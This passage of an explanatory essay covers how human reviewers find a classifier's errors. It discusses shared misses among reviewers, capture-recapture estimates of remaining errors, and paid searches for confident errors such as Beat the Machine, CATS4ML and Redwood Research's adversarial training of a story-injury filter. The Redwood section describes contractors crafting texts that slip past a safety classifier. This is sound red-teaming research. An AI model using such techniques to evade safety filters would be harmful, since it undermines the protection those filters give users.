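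The first conclusion is stronger than the second. A participant who ignored the crowd's marks and picked messages at random would have had an overlap of about 26%, 72% and 80%, because the crowds had already covered that much of the set. The observed figures for the two larger crowds are only seven points higher. Participants clearly didn't treat the crowd's verdict as a reason to skip a message, but the growing overlap doesn't show that they made a special effort to check larger crowds. With eleven stored testers, about 20% of the messages had no judgement from the crowd, and only 13% of the participants' judgements were on those messages.

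Participants also answered a questionnaire cautiously. When asked whether the crowd's judgements were correct, 24 gave a qualified yes, 10 said yes, and 4 said no. Participants reported less frustration with six or eleven stored testers (5.4 and 5.3 on a 21-point scale) than alone (7.4). Shinsel and colleagues suspect that people enjoyed belonging to a group that was finding errors. But the differences across the four conditions were not significant overall (p = 0.122), so the evidence that the groups reduced frustration is weak.

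### Students, stored judgements and newsgroup labels

All the testers were students in a supervised study. Crowd workers hired online may have more practice at judging messages, but those paid a fixed amount per task have a reason to hurry. The study therefore doesn't show how many hired workers it would take to match six or eleven students.

The testers in the crowd also did not interact. In a real group, a tester might notice that someone had overruled them and look at the message again, or two testers might agree to divide the list. This could reduce both duplication and false acceptances, but it could also spread a mistake if later testers copied the first verdict they saw.

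The classifier had only four topics and each set had fewer than 200 messages, so a few people could cover most of the material. If a firm that filters millions of web pages gave each of eleven reviewers a random selection, they would almost never see the same page. The benefit of adding reviewers would shrink much more slowly there, unless the firm sent them all to the same low-confidence pages.

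Finally, the gold label was the newsgroup where the author had posted the message. If someone asked a Christian newsgroup to recommend Bible software for Windows, the gold label would be "Religion", but a sensible tester could well approve the classifier's label "Computers", and the study would record a false acceptance. Some of the errors that remained after eleven testers may be of this kind, and more testers would approve them too.

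### Checking more outputs or checking each one twice

The stored testers did not divide the work. At about 51 messages each, four people could have judged a whole set once, and six could have judged every message at least once and half of them twice. Shinsel and colleagues warn that under a strict division, where no two testers judge the same message, nobody corrects a false acceptance, and the set looks fully tested even though errors remain.

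The invented hate-speech filter illustrates the trade-off. It has labelled 1,000 pages, 100 of them wrongly. Suppose the firm can pay for 200 judgements and a reviewer recognises three quarters of the errors they see. If the firm buys one judgement on each of 200 random pages, its reviewers will see about 20 errors, find 15 and wrongly approve 5. If it buys two judgements on each of 100 random pages, they will find at most about 10 errors, even if the second reviewer catches everything the first one missed.

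Two reviewers who check the same pages can never find more errors than the sum of what each finds alone. If they check separate random pages, they can expect to find that sum. So if all pages are equally likely to be wrong, a firm that only wants to find as many errors as possible should give its reviewers different pages.

A second look at items that reviewers have already checked can find more errors than a first look at random new ones. In the Reuters example from Groce and colleagues, about 16 of the 25 stories chosen by the low-confidence rule had wrong labels. A reviewer who misses a quarter of wrong labels would approve about 4 of those 16. A second look at the 25 stories could catch several of these, while a first look at 25 random stories would find fewer than one error on average. Checking the next stories on the priority list may still be better than either, so a second look is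 useful mainly after reviewers have worked through the suspicious part of the list. It is also more useful when a false acceptance does more harm than an unchecked label, for instance because nobody will look at an approved item again.

Later studies of human labelling support spreading labels over many items for some purposes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports how well a few people's labels predict those of a larger panel, using three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. The first additional label on an item improved the predictions considerably, but the next improved them only 32–38% as much. Spreading a fixed budget over many items worked better than concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget levels, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. However, the aim was to predict people's answers, not to find a classifier's errors.

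The best division can be quite different when the aim is different. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two models, one made worse by randomly altering 30% of its answers. They looked for the smallest number of human judgements that would reliably reveal the difference. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 judgements for social media comments rated for toxicity, with one judgement per comment, and 5,000 for chatbot conversations rated for safety, with 40 per conversation.

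The simulation for the toxicity ratings also shows that judgements from the same person are not fully independent. In the original data, the same people had rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues took this into account, the number of judgements needed rose from 500 to 2,500. An unusually lenient reviewer is lenient on every item, so adding items for the same few reviewers adds less information than the raw count suggests.

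A firm can decide how many judgements to collect on each item as the judgements come in. Shinsel and colleagues propose moving messages to the top of the list when testers disagree about them and to the bottom when testers agree. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback using Linguistic Analysis* (2025), hired crowd workers sorted user feedback by the quality it concerned, such as security. Their accuracy generally fell quickly as agreement among them fell, so the paper suggests collecting judgements on each item until a certain number of workers agree.

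How reliable agreement is depends on the task. Shinsel and colleagues cite a study of reCAPTCHA, which has web users transcribe words from scanned print. In that study, answers that five people agreed on were correct 96% of the time. Five people are unlikely to make the same mistake in transcribing a word, because there are many ways to get it wrong. A reviewer judging a label has only two options, and Shinsel and colleagues suspect that unsure testers tend to choose "right". Several testers can therefore easily approve the same wrong label, which would end the review under a rule that stops once testers agree.

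## Why several reviewers miss the same errors

When several reviewers judge the same label, the firm needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can count an error as found if any reviewer reports it, or only if a majority do. Under both rules, how much another reviewer helps depends on how often several reviewers miss the same error (a shared miss).

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose five reviewers judge a wrongly labelled page and the firm accepts the majority's verdict. The wrong label survives if three, four or five of them approve it. Let p be the probability that any one reviewer approves it, and assume that the reviewers decide independently. There are ten ways to choose the three who approve, each with probability p³(1 − p)². There are five ways to choose four, each with probability p⁴(1 − p), and all five approve with probability p⁵. The wrong label therefore survives with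 probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| | p = 0.30 | p = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three approve | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Exactly four approve | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| All five approve | less than 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Wrong label survives | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The vote roughly halves a false-acceptance rate of 0.30 but raises a rate of 0.58. Adding reviewers helps only when the rate is below 0.5, meaning that most people in the reviewer pool would recognise the error. If most would approve it, a larger group is more likely to approve it too.

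Adding reviewers can increase the share of errors approved even when the average approval rate is below 0.5. Suppose a reviewer approves each error in one half of the set with probability 0.30 and each error in the other half with probability 0.58. A single reviewer approves 44% of all errors, a majority of five approves 41%, and a majority of thirteen approves 39%. With larger groups the share rises towards 50%, because a very large group corrects almost all of the first half and approves almost all of the second.

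*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) described this pattern for computer programs. Engineers can have several teams write the same program separately and let the programs vote on each output when a failure could kill people, as in flight control. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the system was most reliable with seven programs, and adding more made it less reliable.

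### How unequal difficulty produces shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs do not fail independently if some inputs are harder than others for programmers in general. Engineers had often assumed independence, which roughly holds for hardware parts that wear out. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies equally well to reviewers.

For each error, let m be the share of the reviewer pool that would miss it. Two reviewers drawn at random from the pool both miss that error with probability m². The variance of m is the mean of m² minus the square of the mean, so across all errors

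probability that both miss = (mean of m)² + variance of m

Suppose half of the hate-speech filter's errors are plain insults, which 10% of reviewers miss, and the other half are coded insults, which 50% miss. The mean of m is 0.30 and its variance is 0.04, so two reviewers both miss 0.30² + 0.04 = 0.13, or 13%, of the errors. Someone who knew only the mean would expect 0.30², or 9%.

The two reviewers in this example never communicate, and their verdicts on any given page are independent. But an error that the first reviewer misses was probably a coded insult, which the second reviewer is also more likely to miss. The second reviewer therefore misses 43% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 30% of all errors.

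The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. They also warn that a low average failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. In another hypothetical example, a program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Five voting programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed when difficulty varies as it does in the example. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distribution of difficulty because they had almost no data on it, so the size of this gap is only an illustration.

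Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires at least two people to separately verify certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them. Separate verification stops one person from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake because some pairs of faces are hard for almost everybody to tell apart. If people wrongly confirm easy and hard false matches at the rates in the insult example, 13% of false matches will pass both checks.

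### What the student testers left behind

The effect can be large, as in Shinsel and colleagues' study, where students each tested a newsgroup classifier for ten minutes. A single tester found on average 9.8 of about 28 errors, a miss rate of 65%. If all the errors were equally hard to find and the testers worked independently, six testers together would miss 0.65⁶ of the errors, or 7.5%, and eleven would miss 0.65¹¹, or 0.9%.

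| Errors that nobody found | 1 tester | 6 testers | 11 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if all errors are equally hard | 18.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected if 18 are easier and 10 are very hard | 18.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Observed | 18.2 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The middle row assumes that testers miss each of the 18 easier errors 48% of the time and each of the 10 hard ones 95% of the time. This model is only an illustration, and Shinsel and colleagues did not fit one like it. Its close match to the data is weak evidence for it, because it has three adjustable numbers and only three observations to match. It also ignores outvoting, because an error counts as found if one tester rejected the label, even if most of the others approved it.

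A weaker conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of 18 and 10. Eleven testers together missed 5.5 of the 28 errors, or about 20%. If they worked independently, the mean of m¹¹ must be about 0.20, so at least some errors must have an m of 0.86 or more. Nearly every tester must therefore have missed those errors.

As the group grows, a larger share of the errors it misses seems to be errors that testers wrongly approved rather than errors they never saw. The single stored tester missed about 18 errors but approved only 3.1 of them, and the other 15 were on messages that this tester never judged. Six testers missed 8.4 errors, and their majority verdict was wrong on 8.2. These may not all be the same errors, because a minority of testers may have rejected some of the labels that the majority approved. Still, the figures suggest that at least one tester had approved many of the errors that the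 six missed.

The tool probably contributed to both of the ways testers missed the same errors. Its recommendations steered all of them away from the same high-confidence errors. It also showed them all the same text and proposed topic, so a message that misled one tester was likely to mislead the next.

### Pairing reviewers who find different errors hard

A firm can reduce shared misses by drawing its two reviewers from different pools. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programmers who use different methods. For each error, let a be the share of pool A that would miss it and b the share of pool B. If the firm takes one reviewer from each pool, then

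probability that both miss = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same errors tend to be hard for both pools, and negative if the errors that are hard for one pool tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, which a variance can never be, the pair misses fewer errors than two independent reviewers would.

Suppose half of the filter's errors involve coded insults against one religious group and half against another. Pool A misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, while pool B misses 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Every reviewer still misses 30% of errors on average. Two reviewers from the same pool both miss 13% of errors, as before, but a reviewer from pool A and one from pool B both miss only 5%, because the covariance between the two pools' miss rates is −0.04.

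Real reviewers may not differ in such a useful way. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues tested the idea on people who looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The researchers had planted eight faults in each program, taken from faults they had seen in fieldwork at signalling contractors. The participants were computer science students with some training in signalling. Twenty-seven read the code, and 36 ran the program and examined its behaviour.

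The next table shows the share of faults that two people would be expected to leave.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people running tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairs of one code reader and one person running tests left the fewest faults in both programs, even though code readers were the better group on average. In Program 2, the mixed pair missed fewer faults than it would have if the two people's misses were independent (covariance −0.038). For example, 15% of code readers missed one fault that 94% of those running tests missed, while 81% of code readers missed another that only 28% of those running tests missed. In Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive (0.004), yet mixing still helped. A firm's alternative to a mixed pair is two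 people who use the same method, and such pairs do worse than independence predicts because faults vary in difficulty.

These percentages come from multiplying individual miss rates, since nobody in the experiment worked in pairs. Eight faults are also too few to show how common negative covariance is. But the misses did follow some pattern. Four of the 16 faults concerned labels for sections of a train's route. Code readers missed these 70% of the time, and people running tests missed them 29% of the time. For the other 12 faults, the rates were 33% and 55%. If such a pattern held for a new program, a manager could choose the pair without first measuring the difficulty of every fault.

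Whether variety helps depends on how good each pool of reviewers is. Littlewood and colleagues prove that a mixed pair does better than either same-method pair when the two same-method pairs are equally good. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the mean of a × b can't exceed the square root of (mean of a²) × (mean of b²). But if one pool is much weaker, two reviewers from the stronger pool may miss fewer errors than one from each, even when the covariance is negative.

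Training can create a similar trade-off. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of a program makes each one more reliable but may make them more alike. Likewise, a firm that trains all its reviewers on the same examples of coded insults could improve each reviewer but leave them all missing the same errors.

### Shared tools and shared chatbots

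Reviewers from different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes if they use the same tool. In *FourEyes*, Song, Fok and colleagues (2019) studied this in image segmentation, where crowd workers outline an object in a photograph. They cite an earlier finding that workers who trace an object with a polygon tool often leave out part of it if the picture doesn't scroll automatically. Hiring more workers doesn't correct such a mistake, because most of them will make it.

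Song and colleagues built four segmentation tools and had 288 crowd workers outline 51 objects in 12 indoor scenes. They then compared groups of equal size that had used either one tool or a mixture. Combining answers from different tools could make the result significantly more accurate. The mixtures always did better than their weakest tool and at least about as well as their best. The advantage is modest if a firm already knows which tool is best, but firms often don't know this, and Song and colleagues note that performance can vary with the type of object.

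The choice of tool also affected shared misses in the newsgroup experiments, although testers there judged labels rather than tracing outlines, where a combined answer can be partly right. The Mission Aviation Fellowship message was missed by 15 of 24 testers using the low-confidence rule and 4 of 23 using the missing-words rule. At those rates, two testers using the low-confidence rule would both miss it 39% of the time, compared with 11% if each used a different rule. If both used the missing-words rule, the figure would drop to 3%, but they would probably find fewer errors overall, so giving each tester a different rule is safer.

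Crowd workers can also share a tool that the firm didn't give them, such as a chatbot. Suppose each of five workers has a one-in-three chance of copying the same chatbot's answer and otherwise judges alone. Suppose also that the chatbot and the workers judging alone each approve 30% of wrong labels, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Each worker's overall false-acceptance rate is still 30%, so a firm that tests workers one at a time won't notice the copying. But on the errors that the chatbot approves, each worker's rate rises to 53%, so a majority vote is more likely to approve these errors than reject them. The majority of five now approves 21% of all wrong labels, compared with 16% if nobody used the chatbot.

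Workers who use different chatbots may still miss the same errors. For example, all four language models that Wang and Song tested contradicted the gold label on the same 26 sentences. If the classifier is itself a language model, a worker's chatbot may also mark the classifier's errors as correct for the same reason that the classifier made them.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A firm can also use the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many errors remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted this method to inspections. If a second inspector finds most of the errors the first one found, the two have probably found most of the errors there are.

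The simplest version is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Suppose two reviewers check the same pages, each finds 50 errors, and 25 of the errors are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, there must be 100 in total:

estimated total = (50 × 50) / 25 = 100

Together the reviewers found 75 different errors, so about 25 remain.

This works if all the errors are equally hard. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy, and each reviewer finds each of them with probability 0.8, while the other 50 are hard, and each reviewer finds each of them with probability 0.2. Each reviewer still finds 50 errors on average, 40 easy and 10 hard. But on average both now find the same 32 easy errors and 2 hard ones, 34 in total. The estimate falls to (50 × 50) / 34, or about 74. The reviewers have found 66 different errors and would conclude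 that about 8 remain, when 34 do.

The bias comes from the same variance that causes shared misses. The chance that two reviewers both find an error is the square of the average chance of finding one, plus the variance in that chance across errors. Unequal difficulty therefore increases the overlap, which suggests that the reviewers found most of the errors and makes the estimate too low. When reviewers come from different pools, the estimate can be too high. In the second railway program, the negative covariance between a code reader and a person running tests would reduce their overlap and make the estimate about 15% too high.

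In practice, the estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compares several such estimates with actual defect counts from software inspections and reports that the problem was worst with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also reports underestimates, and a correction based on earlier experience reduced them. A firm could calibrate its own correction this way if it had past reviews with a nearly complete count of errors.

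With more than two reviewers, the firm can use a lower bound due to the statistician Anne Chao. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review its use in ecology, where the aim is to estimate how many species a survey has missed. For t reviewers,

errors still unfound ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × (found by exactly one)² / (2 × found by exactly two)

If six reviewers find 12 errors that only one of them reported and 10 that exactly two reported, the bound is (5/6) × 144 / 20, or 6 unfound errors.

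To derive the formula, let f be the probability that a reviewer finds a given error. The probability that none of the t reviewers finds it is (1 − f)ᵗ. The probability that exactly one does is t × f × (1 − f)ᵗ⁻¹, and the probability that exactly two do is (t(t − 1) / 2) × f² × (1 − f)ᵗ⁻². Multiplying the probabilities for zero and two reviewers gives (t − 1) / (2t) times the square of the probability for one. If f is the same for every error, the same relation holds for the expected numbers of errors, and rearranging it gives the formula as an equality. If f varies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unfound errors is at least as large as the formula gives.

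When errors vary in difficulty, a lower bound on the number still unfound is more defensible than a point estimate, but it can be far below the true number. In the illustration with 18 easier and 10 very hard errors, the expected counts for six testers give a bound of about 1.4 when 7.6 errors remain, so a firm that stopped there because the bound was low would stop too early. With eleven testers, the bound rises to 4.2, and 5.7 errors remain. The bound rises because the additional testers find more very hard errors that only one person has reported, and those are the best evidence that similar errors remain unfound.

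### When false alarms distort the estimate

These calculations assume that every reported error is real. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, looked at what happens when crowd workers also report errors that aren't real. The workers searched databases for faulty entries, such as two records for the same restaurant.

In one simulation, 100 of 1,000 pairs of records were duplicates. Each of 100 tasks showed a worker 20 random pairs, and workers recognised 90% of the duplicates they saw. They made 180 correct reports covering 83 different duplicates, 30 of which only one worker had reported. Chung and colleagues estimated the total by dividing the number of duplicates found by 1 minus the share of reports that were the only one for their pair:

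83 / (1 − 30/180) = 99.6

This was almost exactly right. They then let workers wrongly mark 1% of the correct pairs they saw. This added 19 false duplicates to the list and raised the number of pairs reported only once to 46, out of 208 total reports. The estimate became 102 / (1 − 46/208), or 131, more than 30% too high. A pair may be reported only once because the error is hard to spot or because the worker was wrong, but the formula treats every such pair as a hard-to-spot error.

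This is worse when errors are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then produce more false reports than real ones. False alarms raise the estimate and unequal difficulty lowers it, so an estimate may look plausible only because the two biases cancel.

To solve this problem, Chung and colleagues estimated how many items would still change their majority verdict if more workers judged them. A single false alarm then matters less, because other workers soon outvote it. They tested this on three datasets with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The new estimate was more accurate than the alternatives on restaurant records, where workers raised many false alarms, and on product records, where they missed many duplicates. On 1,000 postal addresses, 90 of them malformed, it was too high at first but became accurate as workers made more judgements.

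The method assumes that the majority will eventually be right about every item. If 58% of the pool would approve a page containing a coded insult, the majority verdict will tend to settle on "right" as more workers judge the page, and the estimate will treat it as finished. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't count errors that are very hard to detect.

A firm could instead have experts check a random sample and scale up the number of errors they find. Chung and colleagues object that somebody has to know that the experts missed no errors in the sample, and that a small sample may not be representative. In the full restaurant data, only 106 of 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates, so a 2% sample of about 7,300 pairs would contain two duplicates on average. One more or one fewer duplicate in the sample would change the estimated total by 50. But if errors are common enough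 for a sample to contain dozens, the experts can find errors that most of the reviewer pool would approve.

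## Paying people to find a classifier's confident errors

Reviewers who check a classifier's least confident labels rarely see its confident errors, however many it makes. Beat the Machine, a 2011 project by Attenberg and colleagues, instead paid crowd workers to search for errors themselves.

Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes what led his team to this idea. They had been paying workers to find examples of a category, such as pages with adult content, and training classifiers on them. The workers had no reason to look for anything new, so after a while they submitted pages much like those the team already had. The classifiers did very well on test pages from the same collection but failed with high confidence on kinds of page it lacked.

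### How the team redesigned the task

In the first version, workers submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier did misclassify. The team separately recruited trusted judges to decide the correct labels, which made it harder for workers to game the system. A verdict took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were searching in the right places.

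The second version ran the classifier on each page immediately and showed the worker its answer. A worker who thought the answer was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once a judge agreed.

Workers now had quick feedback, but they mostly used it to find harmless pages that the classifier had labelled hateful. These errors are far more common than missed hate speech because hateful pages are rare, and the firm cared much less about finding them. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong. The payments encouraged this, because if judges wrongly accepted 5% of these claims at 50 cents each, a false claim would earn 2.5 cents on average, more than twelve times the basic payment for a page.

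The third version split the work into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for hateful pages that the filter had labelled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it had labelled hateful. Workers found this easier to understand. The split also let the system reject some submissions without a judge. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject any page that the filter clearly labelled hateful.

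The fourth version made the bonus depend on the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier mislabelled with 100% confidence and proportionally less for less confident errors, so an error with 75% confidence would earn about 37 cents. They also got a small bonus for some pages that the classifier labelled correctly but without much confidence, such as a hateful page with a hate score of 0.6. *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?* (Provost, 2017) describes a much steeper scale, with a dollar for a page the classifier gets wrong and a tenth of a cent for one it already gets right.

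A bonus of this kind works only if the classifier is more confident about some errors than about others. One of the language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. Workers would earn 45 cents or more for most of such a model's errors, so they would have little reason to look for the most confident ones.

### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues tested the final version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared the workers' submissions with a sample stratified by the classifier's score. For this sample, they divided the scores from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and took the same number of random pages from each. With ten ranges and 1,000 pages, for instance, only 100 pages would have a hate score below 0.1, although most web pages probably score that low. A stratified sample therefore contains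 many more pages the classifier is unsure about than an ordinary random sample does, and usually more errors.

The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the workers' submissions, compared with 9% of the stratified sample. For the adult-content classifier, the figures were more than 25% and 16%.

About a quarter of the errors the workers found were objectionable pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. At that rate, roughly seven in every 100 hate-speech submissions were errors of this kind. By contrast, most errors in the stratified sample were on pages the classifier had been unsure about. Attenberg and colleagues point out that they could have found more errors by including more of these doubtful pages in the sample, but it would then have contained even fewer confident errors.

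These yields don't measure how much work each error took to find. Judges in the stratified sample were given pages to read, while workers had to find their own. Workers also saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the yield excludes pages they tried and dropped. Attenberg and colleagues call the search more efficient than the standard procedure, but they compare errors per page, not per hour or per dollar.

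A rough calculation suggests that the search was still cheaper than labelling random pages. According to Ipeirotis, workers on Mechanical Turk labelled about 2,500 websites an hour for a total of $12. At that price, labelling 20,000 random pages once each would cost $96 and, under the assumptions used earlier, would turn up about one missed hateful page. A worker in Beat the Machine received at most 50 cents for such a page. The firm also had to pay the judges and a fifth of a cent for each unsuccessful submission, but these costs would have to be very large to close the gap.

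### Whether the errors form groups

Finding one error can help the firm learn about others only if the errors have something in common. Attenberg and colleagues tested whether they did by training a new classifier only on errors that the workers had found. It had to separate objectionable pages that the original classifier had passed from harmless pages that the original had flagged. They used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on some of the pages and testing on the rest, with a different division each time. If the errors had nothing in common, training on some of them shouldn't help the new classifier with the others.

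The new classifier did fairly well, and better than one trained and tested in the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Neither classifier did well on the other's pages. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had found whole areas where the original classifier failed systematically and which the stratified sample had not covered.

One weakness of this test is that all the workers' pages were errors, so the correct label was always the opposite of the original classifier's. The new classifier could therefore do well by learning the original rule in reverse, even if the errors had nothing else in common. A roughly reversed rule would work best on confident errors, which are far from the boundary between the categories, and worse on near misses. This could explain why the workers' errors were easier to learn and why the result didn't carry over to the stratified sample. A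 stricter test would mix the missed hateful pages with harmless pages that the filter had labelled correctly, and train a new classifier to tell them apart.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the errors formed groups. Ipeirotis reports that once workers had found a gap, such as pornography in several languages, they kept returning to it. The first few repeats are useful because they show that the gap is real, but a firm that pays the full bonus every time will soon be paying for errors it could have predicted. Ipeirotis proposed a lower bonus for confident errors in known gaps and the highest bonus for those the team had not expected. An algorithm can also keep workers from repeating themselves by suggesting where to look. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers receive a simple rule that approximates how the classifier makes its confident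 decisions, and try to find cases that fit the rule but that the classifier gets wrong.

A firm that finds a group of errors can't always correct them easily. Ipeirotis reports that his team couldn't add the errors to the existing classifier without making it worse overall. But a firm that knows its filter misses pornography in certain languages can send pages in those languages to human reviewers.

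Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that he was using the same idea in a later project, asking financial analysts to think of cases of misconduct that a detection system had not yet caught. These analysts were experts in the field, whereas Attenberg and colleagues describe the workers in Beat the Machine as untrained. Akash Kota Raju (2025) presented another game-like version of the method, aimed at systematic errors in overconfident models.

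### Photographs that fooled image classifiers

*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a similar search, which Google researchers ran in 2021 as a public contest called CATS4ML. Participants searched a large public collection of photographs for images that classifiers would get wrong. The contest covered a short list of labels, such as "bird", "canoe" and "nurse". Participants scored points when human raters disagreed with the average answer of several classifiers, and competed for places on a leaderboard.

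Only ten people submitted entries, but they produced 10,668 different image-label pairs. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, had at least 19 raters judge each pair. They treated the answer as clear if at least 66% of the raters said the label applied, or at least 66% said it didn't.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters had no clear answer | 4,104 | 38% |
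| Clear answer, all six classifiers right | 1,784 | 17% |
| Clear answer, one to five classifiers wrong | 4,070 | 38% |
| Clear answer, all six classifiers wrong | 710 | 7% |

Fewer than half of the submissions therefore exposed a clear error by at least one classifier. The classifiers dated from 2015 to 2022, so these shares may differ for newer ones.

Raters who checked the 710 pairs that fooled all six classifiers could choose from a list of reasons for the mistake. For 55% of the pairs, at least a quarter of the raters blamed an object with a similar shape. For 33%, at least a quarter blamed an unusual depiction of the object, and for 30%, a misleading background. Because the raters looked at the images themselves, this result doesn't have the weakness of the cross-validation test, though the list of reasons may have influenced their answers.

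The contest also shows why somebody other than the searcher has to check each error. More than half of the pairs with the label "bird" had no clear answer, even though the label seems simple. Some of these images were artistic depictions, and whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird depends on the classifier's purpose. Someone who looks for images that confuse a classifier will find many that confuse people too. If a single judge had decided each case, many of these images would have counted as classifier errors.

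### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid people to search for a classifier's errors because it wanted to make a classifier that would almost never fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes this work, which was practice for uses where a single failure could be catastrophic. The researchers used adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs that a classifier gets wrong and train it on them.

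The team chose a harmless task on which people without special training could recognise a failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The classifier failed when it let through a continuation that contained an injury.

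The team hired contractors to search for errors, mainly through Upwork and Surge, which supply freelance or data-labelling workers. Unlike the workers in Beat the Machine, these contractors wrote or rewrote the text themselves, and they could see the classifier's score as they worked. Some also had a software tool to help. Contractors could submit a text if its score fell below a threshold and they still thought it described an injury.

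The team then retrained the classifier with about 19,000 examples from these searches. About two thirds of them were automatic paraphrases of texts that people had written. The team removed the same number of ordinary examples, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples, not their number.

### Measuring how long a failure takes to find

In the main comparison, contractors used the tool to search for failures over 14 days. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor to one of four versions of the classifier, without telling them which. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out automatically after five minutes without activity. Other contractors checked whether each submitted text described an injury. The team then divided the total time spent on each version by the number of successful texts.

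This measures effort better than the yield in Beat the Machine does, because it includes the time contractors spent on unsuccessful attempts. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one version looked stronger only because weaker searchers had worked on it.

Finding a failure took roughly twice as long with the fully retrained classifier as with the original. The first two rows of the table show the results of a smaller experiment that compared searches with and without the tool. The last two rows come from a separate test on ordinary continuations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

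| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Failures per 100,000 continuations let through | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

For the test on ordinary text, the team collected 100,033 new continuations, and at least two people labelled each one. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them, of which the classifier missed two before retraining and two after. It missed so few partly because the team had set a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

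So the search became twice as hard while the measured error rate stayed about the same. Retraining may still have reduced the error rate on ordinary text, because the test of 100,000 continuations was too small to reliably detect even a halving. Halving the true rate would have meant missing one injury on average instead of two, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

### What the contractors had reason to look for

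Another limitation was that contractors often wrote borderline cases, because the task required a text that scored low but still counted as an injury. In one text that fooled the retrained classifier, a woman who has just died sees her father beside her in the afterlife. This implies that he has died too, but the text never describes his death. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the texts from the searches, compared with 0.4% of ordinary continuations.

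Ziegler and colleagues found that members of their own team could produce more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because the team searched differently. After the paper appeared, one team member spent about 40 minutes writing a text that contained a sudden, explicit death, and the retrained classifier put the probability of injury at only 0.1%. So even if contractors needed a long time to find a failure, the remaining failures weren't necessarily minor.

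The team later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that their first public account had been too positive. They suspected that much of the improvement in search time came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' writing style rather than getting better at detecting injuries in general. They also thought they should have rewarded contractors for finding more serious failures and retrained the classifier more often. They had updated it only once while collecting the last set of examples, so contractors could keep using a trick that had already worked.

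Beat the Machine's bonus has a similar problem, because it depends on the classifier's confidence and not on how much harm the error could do. Suppose the filter gives a page of mild insults a hate score of 0 and a page that calls for violence a score of 0.3. It labels both pages harmless, with confidence 1.0 and 0.7. A proportional bonus would pay 50 cents for the insults and 35 cents for the call to violence, though the second page would probably upset an advertiser much more. A firm could have the judges rate each error's severity and include the rating in the bonus, but the judges might then disagree more often.

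### Why a search doesn't measure the error rate

The number of errors workers find in these searches can't be used to estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because nobody knows how likely the workers were to choose any particular page.

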